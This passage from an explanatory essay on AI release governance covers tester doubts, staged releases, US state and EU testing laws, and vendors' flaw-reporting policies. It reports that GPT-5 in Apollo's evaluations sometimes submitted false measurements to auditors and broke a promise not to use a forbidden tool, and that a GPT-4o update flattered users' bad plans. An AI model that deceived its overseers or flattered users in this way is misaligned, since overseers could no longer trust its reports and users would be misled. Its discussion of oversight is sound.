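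This case alone can't show that testers' hunches are usually right. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If testers feel uneasy about every update, a company that always listened to them would never release anything.

A sensible rule would let a tester's doubt delay a release but not cancel it. The delay gives the developer time to test for the problem the tester suspects. OpenAI's staff could have written 200 conversations in which someone describes a foolish plan, run them on the old and new versions, and counted how often each version agreed with the plan. This might have taken a day or two. The developer should also decide before testing starts who can order a delay, and it shouldn't be the person responsible for meeting the launch date.

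Outside testers usually have even less power. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors or broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool, although it deceived less often than o3. Releasing GPT-5 may have been reasonable, since it was replacing a worse model, but OpenAI alone made that decision.

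### Releasing in stages

A developer who isn't sure about a model can release it to a few people first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations used it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

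On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Defenders had about two months with a model this capable before everyone else, and Anthropic had time to build and test the safeguards. By November the staged release had become a permanent division between two versions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

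A limited release suits a danger like hacking, where the developer knows what she's worried about and who would benefit from early access. It is less useful for finding unexpected problems, because security teams are unlikely to ask a model whether to stop taking their medication. A small group may also miss rare failures. GPT-4o's limited trial was one stage of its release, but it did no good because OpenAI measured the wrong thing. The developer needs to decide in advance what result would stop her from moving to the next stage. She can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

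### What the law requires

No law in the table below requires a developer to have outsiders test a general-purpose model before releasing it. The state laws apply mainly to large developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the rules in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

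| Law | Main requirements | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No required test before release |
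| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (since August 2025 for general-purpose models) | For the most powerful models: adversarial testing, risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | Developers may do the testing themselves |

Illinois goes further than any other state, but its yearly audit doesn't ensure that each model is tested, because a company could release a model just after one audit and replace it before the next.

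Of the four, only the EU requires adversarial testing. Companies that sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice commit to having independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act separately provides for outside assessment of some high-risk products, such as certain medical devices, before they go on sale.

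It isn't clear that the state laws or the EU's rules for powerful models would have stopped the GPT-4o update. They focus on catastrophic or large-scale harm, and praising a bad business plan doesn't obviously qualify. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also applies only after something has gone wrong.

### How companies treat reports about behaviour

Since the law leaves most of this to developers, an outsider who finds a failure depends on the company's own policy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI.

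Policies that do address AI tend to favour flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs:

| Type of flaw | Share of policies accepting it |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Hijacking a model through text it reads | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 27% |
| False or invented statements | 17% |

The reason is practical. An engineer can usually tell when a data leak is fixed, but a model will always make some false statements, and a company could not afford to pay for each one. The OLMo exercise therefore asked testers to show that the model failed unusually often on a defined kind of request. Other companies could accept reports about behaviour on the same terms.

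The policies are a poor match for the harm people report. Piao and colleagues compared them with cases in the AI Incident Database and found that most incidents involved harmful or misleading content. A company's policy usually lets researchers report ways to copy its model, but a researcher who finds that the model gives dangerous medical advice may have no way to report it.
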